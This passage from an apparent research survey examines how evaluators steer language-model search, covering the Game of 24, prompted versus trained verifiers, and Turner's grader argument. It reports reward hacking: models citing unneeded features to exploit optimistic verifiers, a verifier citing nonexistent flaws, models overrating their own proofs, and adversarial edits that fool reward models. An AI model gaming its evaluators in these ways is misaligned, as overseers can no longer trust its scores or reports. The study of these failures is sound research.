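The argument is right about where the content is, but that does not settle where the objective is. If someone changes the target from 24 to 26 and the evaluator follows the change, the best step changes from 6 to 16 even though the arithmetic in the weights stays the same. The two goals differ only in the pointer. The general-purpose search that Wentworth describes also takes its goal as an input, and that input need not contain the knowledge required to meet it.

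*Goals selected from learned knowledge* builds an approach to AI safety on this point. The usual approach tries to create a goal in a system by rewarding examples of it. The essay proposes letting a system learn rich concepts by any method and then selecting one as its goal, for instance by naming it. It compares this to explaining kindness to an alien. Someone who can only show examples might teach the alien a related idea instead, such as charity, while someone who shares some language with it can say "kindness" and add more words to narrow down the meaning.

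Training labels, like prompts, may point to a concept the model already has. A commenter on the essay says that, on one view, reinforcement learning from human feedback also selects among things the model has already learned. ThinkPRM is consistent with this, since Khalifa and colleagues needed only 1,000 written checks to turn a general model into a good verifier, and that is few for teaching mathematics from scratch. If this view is right, prompting and training differ in whether someone specifies the concept with words or examples, and in whether the choice can still be changed after training.

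The essay concedes that the model's concept may not match the one its designers had in mind, and that its meaning can shift if the network keeps learning. The same criterion may therefore select a different objective after a model update. How much this matters depends on how tightly the words constrain the concept. It matters little for the number 24, for example, because competent models hardly differ in how they interpret it.

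### "Good proof"

A criterion such as "good proof" leaves far more for the model to decide. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on the same olympiad proofs with three grading prompts. Under each prompt, the models judged whether a proof was correct. One prompt offered little further guidance, one required strict checking of every step, and one used a scoring rubric. The choice of prompt affected every model's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected. The strict prompt caused the largest drop, 27.3% for GPT-5.2, and biased models toward rejecting correct proofs.

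The weights did not change between those prompts, so the wording partly determined what counted as "correct". But models also differed when given the same wording. In a later test, one open model found 137 of 140 known errors using a set of 12 specialized prompts, while another found only 90 with the same set.

In some of the failures, the model applied its own criterion. Given the open-ended prompt and a proof with a gap, one model invented the missing argument and accepted the proof. It was in effect judging whether the proof could be completed rather than whether it was complete. When Naik and colleagues searched for better prompts, they found one that makes use of this tendency. It tells the model to repair the proof and then reject it if the repairs were more than trivial.

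So the pointer argument is strongest when the criterion is vague, and adding detail to the criterion moves some of the content from the weights into the text. Even the human standard involved a choice, since for two of the three sets of proofs, Naik and colleagues counted only a grade of 7 out of 7 as correct but also ran a version that accepted a 6.

Training a verifier on human grades can define what counts as a "good proof", though perhaps not as intended. Shao and colleagues first rewarded the verifier in DeepSeekMath-V2 only for using the right format and matching the experts' scores. The verifier could earn full reward for giving a flawed proof the right score while citing flaws that did not exist. After they added a reward for sound criticism, the rated quality of its analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96. Its scores, which are all that a search rule uses, were no more accurate than before,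 so the improvement could not be detected from them alone.

### An exact goal test with a poor heuristic

In some systems nobody needs to interpret the goal. In *Ax-Prover* (2025), a prover writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A separate verifier compiles the final file and accepts it only if it has no errors or placeholders for missing parts. The verifier doesn't write or alter proofs. It is needed because the prover sometimes reaches its step limit or stops while errors remain.

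The test defines success exactly but gives little guidance on how to get there, so a poor heuristic can still misdirect the search. In the Game of 24, for example, suppose the goal test is changed to 26 but the evaluator still scores steps perfectly for 24. With 4, 4 and 10 left, the evaluator ranks 10 − 4 = 6 first and ties the other nine results, including 4 × 4 = 16, the only step that can lead to 26. If the search keeps one candidate, it always discards the 16. If it keeps five and breaks ties at random, it keeps the 16 with probability 4/9. If it keeps all ten, the heuristic makes no difference.

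Where the objective lies here depends partly on the search rule. The goal test determines what the system may return, so we can safely predict that it will return 26 or nothing. The heuristic directs a narrow search toward 24. A designer might well prefer some answer to none, and have the program return its highest-scoring candidate when nothing passes the test. The heuristic would then also determine the output in exactly the cases where it was wrong.

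### One model as proposer and evaluator

The final DeepSeekMath-V2 model both writes proofs and checks them. For the hardest problems, it writes 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times. The search keeps the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and pairs each with eight of its checks, favoring those that found problems. The model then uses these pairs to write improved proofs. This repeats until a proof passes all 64 checks, for at most 16 rounds.

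When the proposer and evaluator share one set of weights, retraining the evaluator also changes the proposer, unless the weights are copied first. The two roles are still different functions because their inputs differ. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models check their own solutions to hard math problems, and each judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. The two shares would have been equal if a model had approved every step, so each model must have flagged more incorrect steps than correct ones.

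The rubric alone did not produce honest checking in DeepSeekMath-V2. Before Shao and colleagues trained it to check honestly, the model tended to declare its own proofs correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. In training, the model graded each proof it wrote, and the reward was 0.76 times the proof's quality plus 0.24 times the quality of the self-assessment. A worthless proof that the model accurately marks as worthless earns up to 0.24, while the same proof with a claim of perfection earns nothing. Training changed the model's weights but not the stated criterion for a good proof, which suggests that the objective did not lie entirely in the written rubric.

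Honesty does not help with errors that the model can't recognize. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a set of methods for research in economic theory, warns that a model that is the only critic of its own work "cannot flag an error it does not perceive". A separate evaluator reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that stronger generators make errors that verifiers find harder to spot.

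When the same weights generate and score answers, a mistake can be both likely and highly rated. If the model writes a flawed proof 90% of the time and a sound one 10% of the time, and gives both a score of 1, the flawed proof has a 90% probability under the tilted distribution for every value of $\beta$.

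## Does the search pursue the stated goal or the score?

A search rule keeps whatever scores highest, so in a literal sense the search always pursues the score. It also pursues the stated goal as long as the highest-scoring candidates meet that goal. An evaluator can rank ordinary candidates well and still badly overrate a few unusual ones, and a search over more candidates is more likely to find those.

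### Turner's argument

In 2022, the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that this makes a whole family of AI designs unsafe. In these designs, an actor proposes plans, a grader evaluates them, and the actor's only aim is a high grade. The argument has four steps:

1. The actor chooses plans for their grades. If the grade is supposed to measure how many diamonds a plan will produce, diamonds matter to the actor only through the grade.
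2. Any grader that people can realistically build will overrate some plans. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence.
3. Picking the highest grade from many plans favors plans whose grades are too high. This is the *optimizer's curse*, and it gets worse as the number of plans grows.
4. In a large enough space of plans, some overrated plan will outscore all the good ones, and a strong enough actor will find it.

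Turner illustrates this with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. One version of the son cares about working hard, while another cares about choosing plans that his mother would rate as hard work. They behave alike at first, but as the second son gets cleverer, he notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and rates plans higher if they involve spending time near the teacher. Eventually he finds plans that get top ratings without any work. A simpler goal wouldn't help, because the son is exploiting errors in his mother's ratings rather than some subtlety in the idea of hard work.

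The argument applies to both prompted and trained evaluators because it doesn't depend on how the evaluator was built. But it only partly fits language-model search. Turner is describing an agent that wants high grades, and explicitly excludes a person who thinks of a few plans and picks the best. In best-of-N, the proposer usually doesn't see the scores and isn't trying to fool the evaluator. The third step still applies because the search picks the highest-scoring candidate, but whether the fourth does depends on how many candidates the proposer writes and how much they vary.

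Rohin Shah objected that considering only two or three plans doesn't make an agent safe, because those plans aren't random and something must have selected them. In language-model search, the proposer selects them. If developers trained the proposer to get high scores from the evaluator that the search uses, much of the selection happened before the search began, and even best-of-4 may choose among plans that already exploit the evaluator's errors.

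Shah also doubted that an agent holding the goal directly would be safer, because it might have learned the wrong one. The son might learn to value challenges instead of hard work and enroll in harder and harder courses while his grades get worse. Turner replied that an agent that cares about diamonds tries not to fool itself about them, whereas an agent that cares about grades looks for errors to exploit. But that doesn't help if the agent cares about the wrong thing. As Shah pointed out, an agent that accidentally learned to value pictures of diamonds would pursue those just as hard.

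Shah's most useful point for search is that a grader can make errors as long as the actor it faces can't exploit them. He added that a grader could examine the reasoning behind a plan as well as the plan itself. Evaluators of written solutions already do some of this, although they see only the reasoning that the proposer writes down. How much search a given evaluator can take before the search finds errors it can exploit is therefore an empirical question.

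### When more search lowers the true score

Measuring this requires the true quality of every selected answer, which is expensive if people have to judge it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on 100,000 pairs of answers that the gold model had labeled. Best-of-N then selected answers by a small model's score, and the gold model's score served as the measure of their true quality.

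As N grew, the gold score first rose and then fell. The curve fitted a simple formula:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

Here $R$ is the gain in gold score, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the divergence of the selected answers from the proposer's usual output. The constant $\alpha$ sets the initial gain, and $\beta$ sets how fast it wears off. The gain peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. With invented values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the gain is 0.99 at N = 16, peaks at 1.25 at about N = 1,400, and is still 1.16 at N = 60,000. The gain from best-of-N can decline slowly because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of N. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

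Not every error causes a decline. Suppose the score is the true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, and both follow normal distributions. The share of any gain in score that is real is then, on average,

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the two variances are equal, half of the gain in score is real. More search still improves the answers, but more slowly than the score rises. The true score can fall only if the errors are of another kind, such as errors that are especially large among the highest-scoring answers.

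These reward models scored whole answers to general instructions, not reasoning steps, and the gold standard was also a model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* later used a similar setup with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, smaller models of up to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 labeled comparisons.

### Training against a flawed verifier

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a program can compute the true score exactly, even for the reasons behind an answer. In this task, rules allow or block an action based on ten features of the situation, such as which tool is involved and who is asking. There are 124,416 possible situations, few enough for a program to work out which features determine each decision. A language model with 4 billion weights explained decisions by citing features, and its true score depended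 on citing the features that determined the decision and no others.

The group trained copies of this model for 150 steps against different verifiers. The exact verifier also scored every explanation, but its scores affected training only in the control runs. Before this training, the true score was 0.731.

| Verifier used in training | True score afterward |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.871 |
| Checks only that the cited features are enough to fix the decision | 0.667 |
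| Checks only that no needed feature is missing | 0.692 |
| Exact, with 5% random misreading of features | 0.821 |
| Exact, with 30% random misreading of features | 0.641 |
| Checks only the decision, not the reasons | 0.714 |
| Prompted language model reads off the cited features | 0.865 |

The second and third verifiers are *optimistic*: they score explanations too high on average. Neither penalizes unnecessary reasons, so the model learned to cite more and more features. The second verifier's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell. The verifiers that misread features at random are *pessimistic* on average. They gave the model nothing to exploit, and their noise only weakened the training signal.

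Dilution can still do as much harm as exploitation. With 30% misreading, the model ended slightly lower than with either optimistic verifier. Arunkumar and colleagues claim only that optimism does more damage for a given amount of ranking error, measured by how often a verifier prefers the worse of two explanations. Relative to ranking error, optimistic verifiers did 2.3 times as much damage. A second implementation gave a ratio of 3.2, but with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5, so it supports the direction of the difference but gives only a rough idea of its size. The first optimistic verifier lowered the true score in all ten replications, by 0.02 to 0.10, compared with about 0.22 in the original runs.

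The prompted judge did no measurable harm, but this was a single run, and the judge only had to identify which features an explanation cited. None of the verifiers was a trained PRM. The experiment was also about training, which can gradually move a proposer toward behavior it rarely showed before. Search with a fixed proposer can shift behavior less, since best-of-N makes a candidate at most N times as likely.

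### Wrong solutions that a PRM overrates

In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) searched directly for solutions that trained PRMs overrate. They took correct solutions to GSM8K problems, used a program to edit them so that the final answer became wrong, and checked whether the PRM's score went up. Their *quality-diversity* search covered 25 kinds of edit and kept the most effective edit of each kind, instead of only the most effective one overall, so it could reveal several different weaknesses.

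When the score of a solution was the average of its step scores, the search fooled Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on about 17% of 107 problems. The largest rise was 0.294 on a scale from 0 to 1, but only 3% of problems had a rise above 0.2. When the score was the lowest step score, the search found just one successful edit. Most of this difference comes from how the two scores are calculated. If a solution's steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the average is 0.7. Adding three more steps at 0.9 raises the average to 0.8 but leaves the lowest score at 0.3.

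Using the lowest score instead of the average isn't a complete defense. On harder MATH problems, 19 edits still succeeded, compared with 41 for the average, though none raised the score by more than 0.020. The choice of PRM also mattered. With a second PRM, based on Llama, the largest rise was only 0.005.

Fine-tuning the Qwen PRM on the edits that had fooled it reduced the share of problems with a successful edit from 14.8% to between 3.7% and 7.4%. The worst remaining edit still raised the score by about 0.2, down from 0.333. Shihab and Afrin also prove that fixing a fraction of the kinds of edit, however large a fraction, doesn't limit how bad the worst remaining kind can be. In a simulation, repairing 96% of the kinds left a weakness 62% as severe as the worst original one. This supports Turner's second step, at least in that repairing many weaknesses doesn't show that a grader is secure.

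The study shows that some wrong solutions are overrated, but a program generated them, and the study involved neither training a proposer nor ordinary search. Whether a search would find such solutions depends on how often its proposer generates similar ones, which is Shah's first objection again.

### More candidates at run time

The third study, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* by Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), raised the number of candidates while keeping the proposer fixed. The proposer was a model that controls a simulated robot arm using camera images and written instructions. At each decision, it generated between 1 and 75 short sequences of movements. The verifier simulated each sequence, scored it for safety and progress, and chose the one with the highest score. The researchers deliberately put errors into the verifier's simulation, such as wrong object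 positions, and rescored every chosen sequence in the correct simulation.

In one task, the robot had to put down a frying pan. As N went from 5 to 75, the verifier's average score for the chosen actions rose from 0.119 to 0.196, while their true score fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The robot almost never completed the task safely, but with a perfect verifier it always did at large N. In a group of tasks near simulated human hands, safe completion fell from 82% to 70% as N went from 30 to 75, and safety violations rose from 10% to 18%.

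Khattar and colleagues picked these examples because they show the effect strongly. The average over all 60 tasks looks different:

| | One candidate | 75 candidates, flawed verifier | 75 candidates, perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe completion | 43.8% | 47.0% | 49.8% |
| Episodes with a violation | 10.3% | 9.1% | 4.5% |

More search therefore helped on average even with a flawed verifier, achieving about half of the possible gain in safe completion but only a fifth of the possible reduction in violations. The remaining violations are harder to filter out because, with more candidates, the search more often chose unsafe actions that the verifier predicted to be safe. Under a rule that considers only actions predicted to be safe, the number of unsafe choices rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75.

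Choosing less greedily helped somewhat. With 75 candidates, choosing at random but favoring high scores, much as in the tilted distribution, raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% under one type of error and from 47.8% to 52.2% under another. This fits the optimizer's curse, since the highest score is the most likely to be too high.

The verifier here was a faulty simulator, not a trained model. Cinquin and colleagues did use a trained PRM in their math experiments, and adding candidates at each step took more computation but left accuracy flat rather than lowering it.

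### Prompted evaluators under stronger search

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) provides the clearest comparable test of a prompted evaluator. A small Qwen model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and was then prompted to judge whether each program was correct. Hidden tests checked whether the programs actually were correct. With one program per problem, the judge accepted about 47% of the programs, and 27% passed the tests. When the search could choose among all 16, the judge accepted about 88% of the chosen programs, but only 29% passed.

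The gap grows partly because the judge can only accept or reject a program. Once it has accepted one program for a problem, more candidates can't raise the score, and the search picks at random among the accepted ones. The extra candidates mostly give the judge more chances to accept something. A finer scale might have separated good programs from bad ones, as it did for Kwok and colleagues, so this experiment tests a crude evaluator more than prompting in general.

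Zhou also trained a model against its own prompted judgments, on GSM8K problems that it had to answer without reasoning first. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. Telling the judge to recompute the answer barely helped, and it still accepted 72% of wrong answers. Making it write down its own answer before comparing reduced that to 1.2%. A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so it can't accept wrong answers more often than it gets those problems wrong itself. This remedy depends on the judge being able to solve the problem, and in the coding test it helped a larger judge but made the small one slightly worse.

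Other evidence is more favorable to prompted evaluators. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a prompted judge a list of criteria for each of many medical and scientific questions. The average gain over a single answer grew from 7.8 points with 4 candidates to 17.2 with 40, with no sign of a peak. Beam search also improved with a larger budget, although one model still did worse on science questions with it than without it. But the final grader was a larger language model applying the same kind of criteria, so any error it shared with the judge would count as an improvement.

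A judge can also look accurate overall but be of little use to a search. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) studied a judge whose scores correlated with reference scores at 0.47 across 5,000 prompts. Much of that correlation came from higher scores on prompts that tend to get good answers, which doesn't help to choose between answers to one prompt. Within a prompt, the correlation was 0.27, and two thirds of the comparisons were ties. In best-of-4, the judge still did better than a random choice, but it captured only 21% of the possible improvement.

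*Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that judges of research agents were less accurate at picking the one sound piece of work from a larger set than at comparing it with a single flawed one. Some of that drop is inevitable, because a random guess is also right less often in a larger set. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) is a closer parallel to Turner's argument. It describes an automatic optimizer that kept revising a system to raise a prompted judge's score. The optimizer ended up imitating vocabulary that the judge scored highly, because that was easier than making the work more precise.

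### Do the two designs fail differently?

None of these studies tests prompted and trained evaluators on the same growing set of candidates while tracking both score and correctness. Xia and colleagues compared both kinds on the same five attempts per task, but didn't increase the number. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025) matches search effort at ten responses, but it compares picking the best response with repeatedly revising one. Most of its judges are also fine-tuned for judging, so it doesn't separate the effects of prompting and training.

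The prompted judges and the Qwen PRM failed in different ways because of how designers turned their judgments into a score, and designers could make the same choices for either kind of evaluator. The prompted judges gave too many ties or accepted too much, and for some of them the prompt's wording determined which way they erred. In Zhou's coding test, judges from two other model families rejected too many programs under a strict prompt and accepted far too many under a lenient one. The Qwen PRM's main weakness was in how its step scores were combined. A PRM that could only accept or reject would also produce ties, and if a prompted judge's step ratings were averaged, high ratings for strong steps would mask a low rating for a weak one.

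Evaluators of the same kind, whether prompted judges or trained PRMs, also share errors. Every edit that fooled the Qwen PRM with averaged scores also fooled the Llama-based one, though often by a tiny margin. After Zhou's training, a panel of three prompted judges from different model families still unanimously accepted 55% of the wrong answers. Adding a second evaluator of the same kind therefore gives less protection than it seems to.

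The repairs differ more clearly than the failures. Shihab and Afrin had to change the PRM's weights, while Zhou changed only what the judge had to write before giving a verdict. Changing the prompt was easier, but it worked only because the judge's weights already enabled it to solve the problems.

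## Does rewriting the evaluator's prompt change what the search looks for?

Zhou's prompt change altered how the judge checked an answer, but the goal was still a correct answer. Changing the goal can fail in more ways. The evaluator may ignore the new criterion, react to wording that should make no difference, or fill gaps in the criterion with its own preferences. Experiments on language-model judges have found all three failures. The strongest recent models mostly follow an explicit new criterion, but they still have to guess at anything it leaves out.

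### Judges that keep the old verdict

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested whether reversing a criterion would reverse a judge model's verdict. The judge decided whether an answer met a criterion, then judged the same answer by the opposite criterion. The test used 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark for which clinicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation. The verdict reversed in only 16.8% of cases when Google's Gemma had written the answers, and in 32.2% when Meta's Llama had.

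Mistral-7B, a small model, wrote the reversed criteria, and the researchers inspected them by hand. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, was another small model, released in 2024, and it was also poor at ordinary grading. When Bagaria and colleagues kept the criterion and replaced an answer that met it with one that violated it, the verdict changed correctly in 37.7% of pairs and in the wrong direction in 17.8%. The judge's failure to follow a reversed criterion may therefore be weak evidence about better judges.

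Nearly all the unchanged verdicts were "violated" both times. Some of these may have been right, because an answer can violate both criteria if the reversed one is not the exact negation of the original. For example, an answer that never mentions vaccines violates both "recommends a vaccine" and "advises against a vaccine".

More capable judges can follow a criterion whether it agrees with or goes against what most people prefer, though not equally well. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) tested Qwen3 models and found that the models were clearly less accurate when the criterion went against the majority preference. If the goal changed, such a judge's errors would tend to favor popular answers.

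Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested newer models, including a frontier one, as judges of whether an AI agent's actions were safe under a written policy. They replaced a strict policy with a lenient one covering the same risks, for example by changing "any violation" to "clear and significant violations". Separately, they reworded the policy without changing its meaning, and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed when they reran the same prompt.

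| Judge | Verdicts that changed under the lenient policy | Verdicts that changed after rewording, beyond normal variation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.5% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% | 7.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.0% | none |

Of the 516 verdicts that changed under the lenient policy, all but one went from unsafe to safe, as expected. Even Gemini, the judge most sensitive to rewording, changed more than four times as many verdicts when the policy itself changed as when only its wording did. These figures don't support Weng and colleagues' conclusion that judges respond about as strongly to cosmetic changes as to real ones. The test is limited, however, because relaxing a policy is a milder change than reversing it, and a shift in the right direction doesn't guarantee that the right verdicts changed.

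*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that judges apply what they read, because it varied the checklist while keeping the judge and the work the same. Claude models graded security reports about invented computer systems, so the researchers knew which reports were correct. The judges passed 96% of the correct reports when given six handwritten checks, but only 4% when given twelve checks written by a model, mostly because the model's checks required things that the task didn't, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access. Using a different Claude model as the judge changed these rates by only a few percentage points.

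### Wording and neighboring criteria

Changing a few words in the prompt moved the F1 score of Khalifa and colleagues' judge by 3 or 4 points. To tell whether such a change is an error, researchers need two wordings that mean the same thing. Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, wrote pairs of equivalent rules for counseling conversations, such as a rule stated positively and the same rule stated with a double negative. If a judge gives the two versions different verdicts, at least one must be wrong, so researchers can detect the error without an answer key.

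Six inexpensive models contradicted themselves in this way in 11% to 15% of cases. One rule, written in Korean, was that the counselor does not finish without summarizing. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly noted that the counselor had summarized, then marked the rule as violated. Claude Opus 5.5 contradicted itself in at most 3.5% of the test cases that Han and Kim constructed. A Claude model had drafted the materials, which may have helped Opus.

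The direction of a numerical scale can matter too. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, renumbered a five-point scale so that 1 meant excellent, then converted the grades back. On a set of summaries, GPT-4o-mini repeated 90% of its grades when rerun with the original prompt, but only 65% when the scale was reversed. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 86% and 82%. Its drop in agreement was also small on three other benchmarks, but was 15.5 points on one with a ten-point scale. A designer who changes a prompt from rating how good a step is to rating how bad it is could run into the same problem, and would also have to make the search keep the lowest-scoring steps.

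Rewording the evaluator's prompt can change the candidates' ranking as well as their scores, and the ranking matters more to a search. Roy and colleagues paraphrased rubrics from several sources and compared the scores before and after. Even for the most stable source, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.70.

The verdict on a criterion can also change when only the other criteria in the prompt change. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this *rubric interference*. The researchers tested for it by grading an answer on one criterion alone, then adding more criteria, changing their order or mixing in irrelevant ones. In one example, Qwen3-14B scored an answer's factual support 3 out of 5 when that was the only criterion, but 2 out of 5 when it also had to grade comprehension and readability.

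On HealthBench, the larger Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways for 88.7% of individual criteria, but all the verdicts matched for only 36% of answers. Scattered changes are enough to produce that gap. If an answer has eight or nine criteria and each verdict changes independently, the chance that all its verdicts match is about $0.887^{8.5} \approx 36\%$. Random variation explains little of the disagreement, since at least 98% of verdicts stayed the same when the models repeated an evaluation.

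Because of interference, adding a requirement to a prompt may also change how the model applies the old ones. The simplest remedy is to judge each criterion in a separate call, which takes more computation. Training can also help. On scientific questions, it raised the agreement between Qwen3-8B's separate and joint verdicts from 77% to 91%, though it gave Qwen3-32B no improvement on HealthBench.

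### Trade-offs the criterion leaves open

A judge that follows its instructions exactly may still have to make its own choices, because criteria can conflict. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, created comparisons in which, for example, one answer is complete and the other is concise. Under the rule in their prompt, an answer wins only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each answer is better on something, the judge must call the comparison undetermined. The rule explicitly banned weighting the criteria or taking a majority vote. The judges didn't have to read the answers, because the prompt listed which one was better on each criterion.

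Six open models, running without reasoning, correctly handled every comparison in which the criteria did not conflict. But they picked a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 conflicts, depending on the model. Pan and colleagues then swapped the two answers to see which choices depended on their order. In all 577 cases where a model picked the same answer both times, that answer was ahead on more criteria, so the models were using the majority vote that the rule banned.

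Reasoning nearly eliminated these majority votes. In a further test with the same rule, three models that reasoned before answering broke it in only 2 of 9,720 judgments. That test differed from the first in several ways, but the majority votes returned when the researchers switched off reasoning in the same models and kept the other settings fixed.

Better reasoning can't supply a trade-off that the prompt omits, however. With the rule in its prompt, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol picked no winners in 400 trials with conflicts. When the prompt didn't specify how to handle trade-offs, it picked a winner in 176 of them, and in 119 of those it never stated the assumption behind its choice. (The second prompt also required a different output format, which may account for some of the difference.)

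Even with a complete rule, a judge may disagree with people about whether there is a conflict. On comparisons where four people all agreed that the criteria conflicted, GPT-6.1-sol picked a winner in 16 of 45 trials despite the rule. In each of those 16 trials, it had rated one answer at least as good as the other on every criterion.

Most searches have to keep or return something, so they can't leave a comparison undecided. The trade-off then depends on the model's tendencies or on numbers in the code, such as the equal weights in Kwok and colleagues' formula. It may be better to set the trade-off through those numbers. *JudgeProfile* (2026) compared 21 judges and found that they often agreed on which answer was clearer or more detailed, even when they preferred different answers overall. Learning new weights for these qualities from examples raised agreement with a target standard from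 66.5% to 72.0%, more than fine-tuning the judge or giving it a rubric did.

Asgari and colleagues also found that changing how the code combined the checks could matter more than rewording them. In a test where model-written checks passed 5.6% of correct reports, three rounds of rewording left the rate unchanged. Allowing each report to fail one check raised the rate to 69.4%.

A vague term can also leave a gap. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) gives the example of an OpenAI rubric for political bias that uses terms such as "legitimate viewpoints". Different political traditions understand that phrase differently, so the model has to choose a meaning in borderline cases. A prompt may also omit a requirement. When Asgari and colleagues removed the checklist and let the judges give a free verdict, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which had not been told to check for completeness, passed every report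 that had missed a planted problem.

### What prompts can reach in theory

Theoretical work suggests that some changes in behavior are beyond any prompt. Aleksandar Petrov, Philip Torr and Adel Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, studied prompts and *prefix-tuning*, which puts trained vectors in front of the text instead of words. Their argument concerns *attention*, the operation by which a language model combines information from different positions in a text. Each position takes a weighted average of information from the others. Suppose position $i$ gives weight $a_{ij}$ to position $j$ in a candidate solution, and the result is $o_i$. If a prompt comes before the solution and receives a share $\lambda_i$ of the weight, then

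$$a'_{ij} = (1-\lambda_i)\,a_{ij},\qquad o'_i = (1-\lambda_i)\,o_i + \lambda_i\,p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the average information from the prompt. If the original weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the prompt takes half the total, they become 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. The first is still twice the second. The prompt adds information but can't change which parts of the solution get more weight relative to one another, whereas retraining can.

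Petrov and colleagues conclude that prompting can bring out skills a model already has but may be unable to teach it a task that needs new attention patterns. This limit on attention holds strictly only for a single layer with fixed inputs. In later layers, the prompt has already changed the inputs, so the relative attention weights can change too. A later paper by the same three researchers, *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024), showed that prefixes can be very powerful for suitably built models.

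In *What's the Magic Word?*, Aman Bhargava, Cameron Witkowski and colleagues (2023) studied which outputs a prompt can reach. They proved limits for a single attention layer, but in their experiments an automated search often found a few prompt tokens that made a chosen word the model's most likely next word, sometimes even when that word had been very unlikely.

A rating is also a short output, so some prompt could probably produce almost any rating for a single step. To serve as a criterion, however, the same prompt must produce the right rating for every step. The numbers 4, 4 and 10 allow ten possible steps, so with two possible ratings there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ patterns of ratings, only one of which is correct for a target of 26. A string of tokens found by automated search also need not be a sentence that states a goal.

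Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, describe a trained model as a Bayesian predictor. On this view, training gives the model a range of hypotheses $h$ about the task it faces, and a prompt is evidence that changes their probabilities:

$$P(h\mid\text{prompt})\ \propto\ P(\text{prompt}\mid h)\,P(h)$$

No prompt can raise the probability of a hypothesis that training left at zero. Genewein and colleagues argue that only tuning the weights can overcome some limits of prompting. These limits hardly matter when the prompt changes the target total from 24 to 26, since a capable model has learned arithmetic with both. They are more likely to matter for a criterion unlike anything in the model's training.

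### From judges to searches

None of the experiments on judges above ran a search with the rewritten prompt, and their error rates don't translate directly into search results. For instance, Bagaria and colleagues' judge marked most answers as violating both a criterion and its opposite. Those answers would tie in best-of-N, so the search would choose among them at random. A search still selects for the old criterion only if the evaluator continues to give higher scores to the candidates that criterion favored.

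The Game of 24 shows how the two kinds of error combine. Suppose 4, 4 and 10 are left and the target changes from 24 to 26. Each rating is independently based on the new target with some probability, and otherwise on the old one. The search keeps only the highest-rated of the ten possible next steps and breaks ties at random.

| Ratings that follow the new target | Search keeps 4 × 4 = 16 (leads to 26) | Search keeps 10 − 4 = 6 (leads to 24) | Search keeps another step |
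|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86% | 6% | 7% |
| 60% | 50% | 30% | 19% |
| 30% | 22% | 62% | 17% |

At 60%, the search is more likely to move toward the new target than the old one, but it finds the right step only half the time. Real errors may not be independent, which would change these odds.

An experiment could test this by changing only the evaluator's prompt and recording what the search returns. Researchers could choose sets of four numbers that can make both 24 and 26, and save the proposer's steps for each position so that every version of the search has the same options. One version would change 24 to 26 only in the opening line of the rating prompt, and another would also correct the worked examples to fit 26. A program can compute which totals are still reachable after each step, so the researchers could check every rating as well as the final result.

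Researchers would need to record the number left at the end of each search before applying a goal test. If it is 26, the search followed the new prompt, and if it is 24, the search kept its old goal. A test for 26 would reject the results of 24. Any other number suggests that the edit damaged the search without redirecting it, although unedited searches sometimes fail too. The researchers would also need a comparison with a search whose prompts specified 26 from the start. In Yao's reruns, the success rate on 100 games varied by about five points by chance, so the experiment would need several hundred games to detect small differences.

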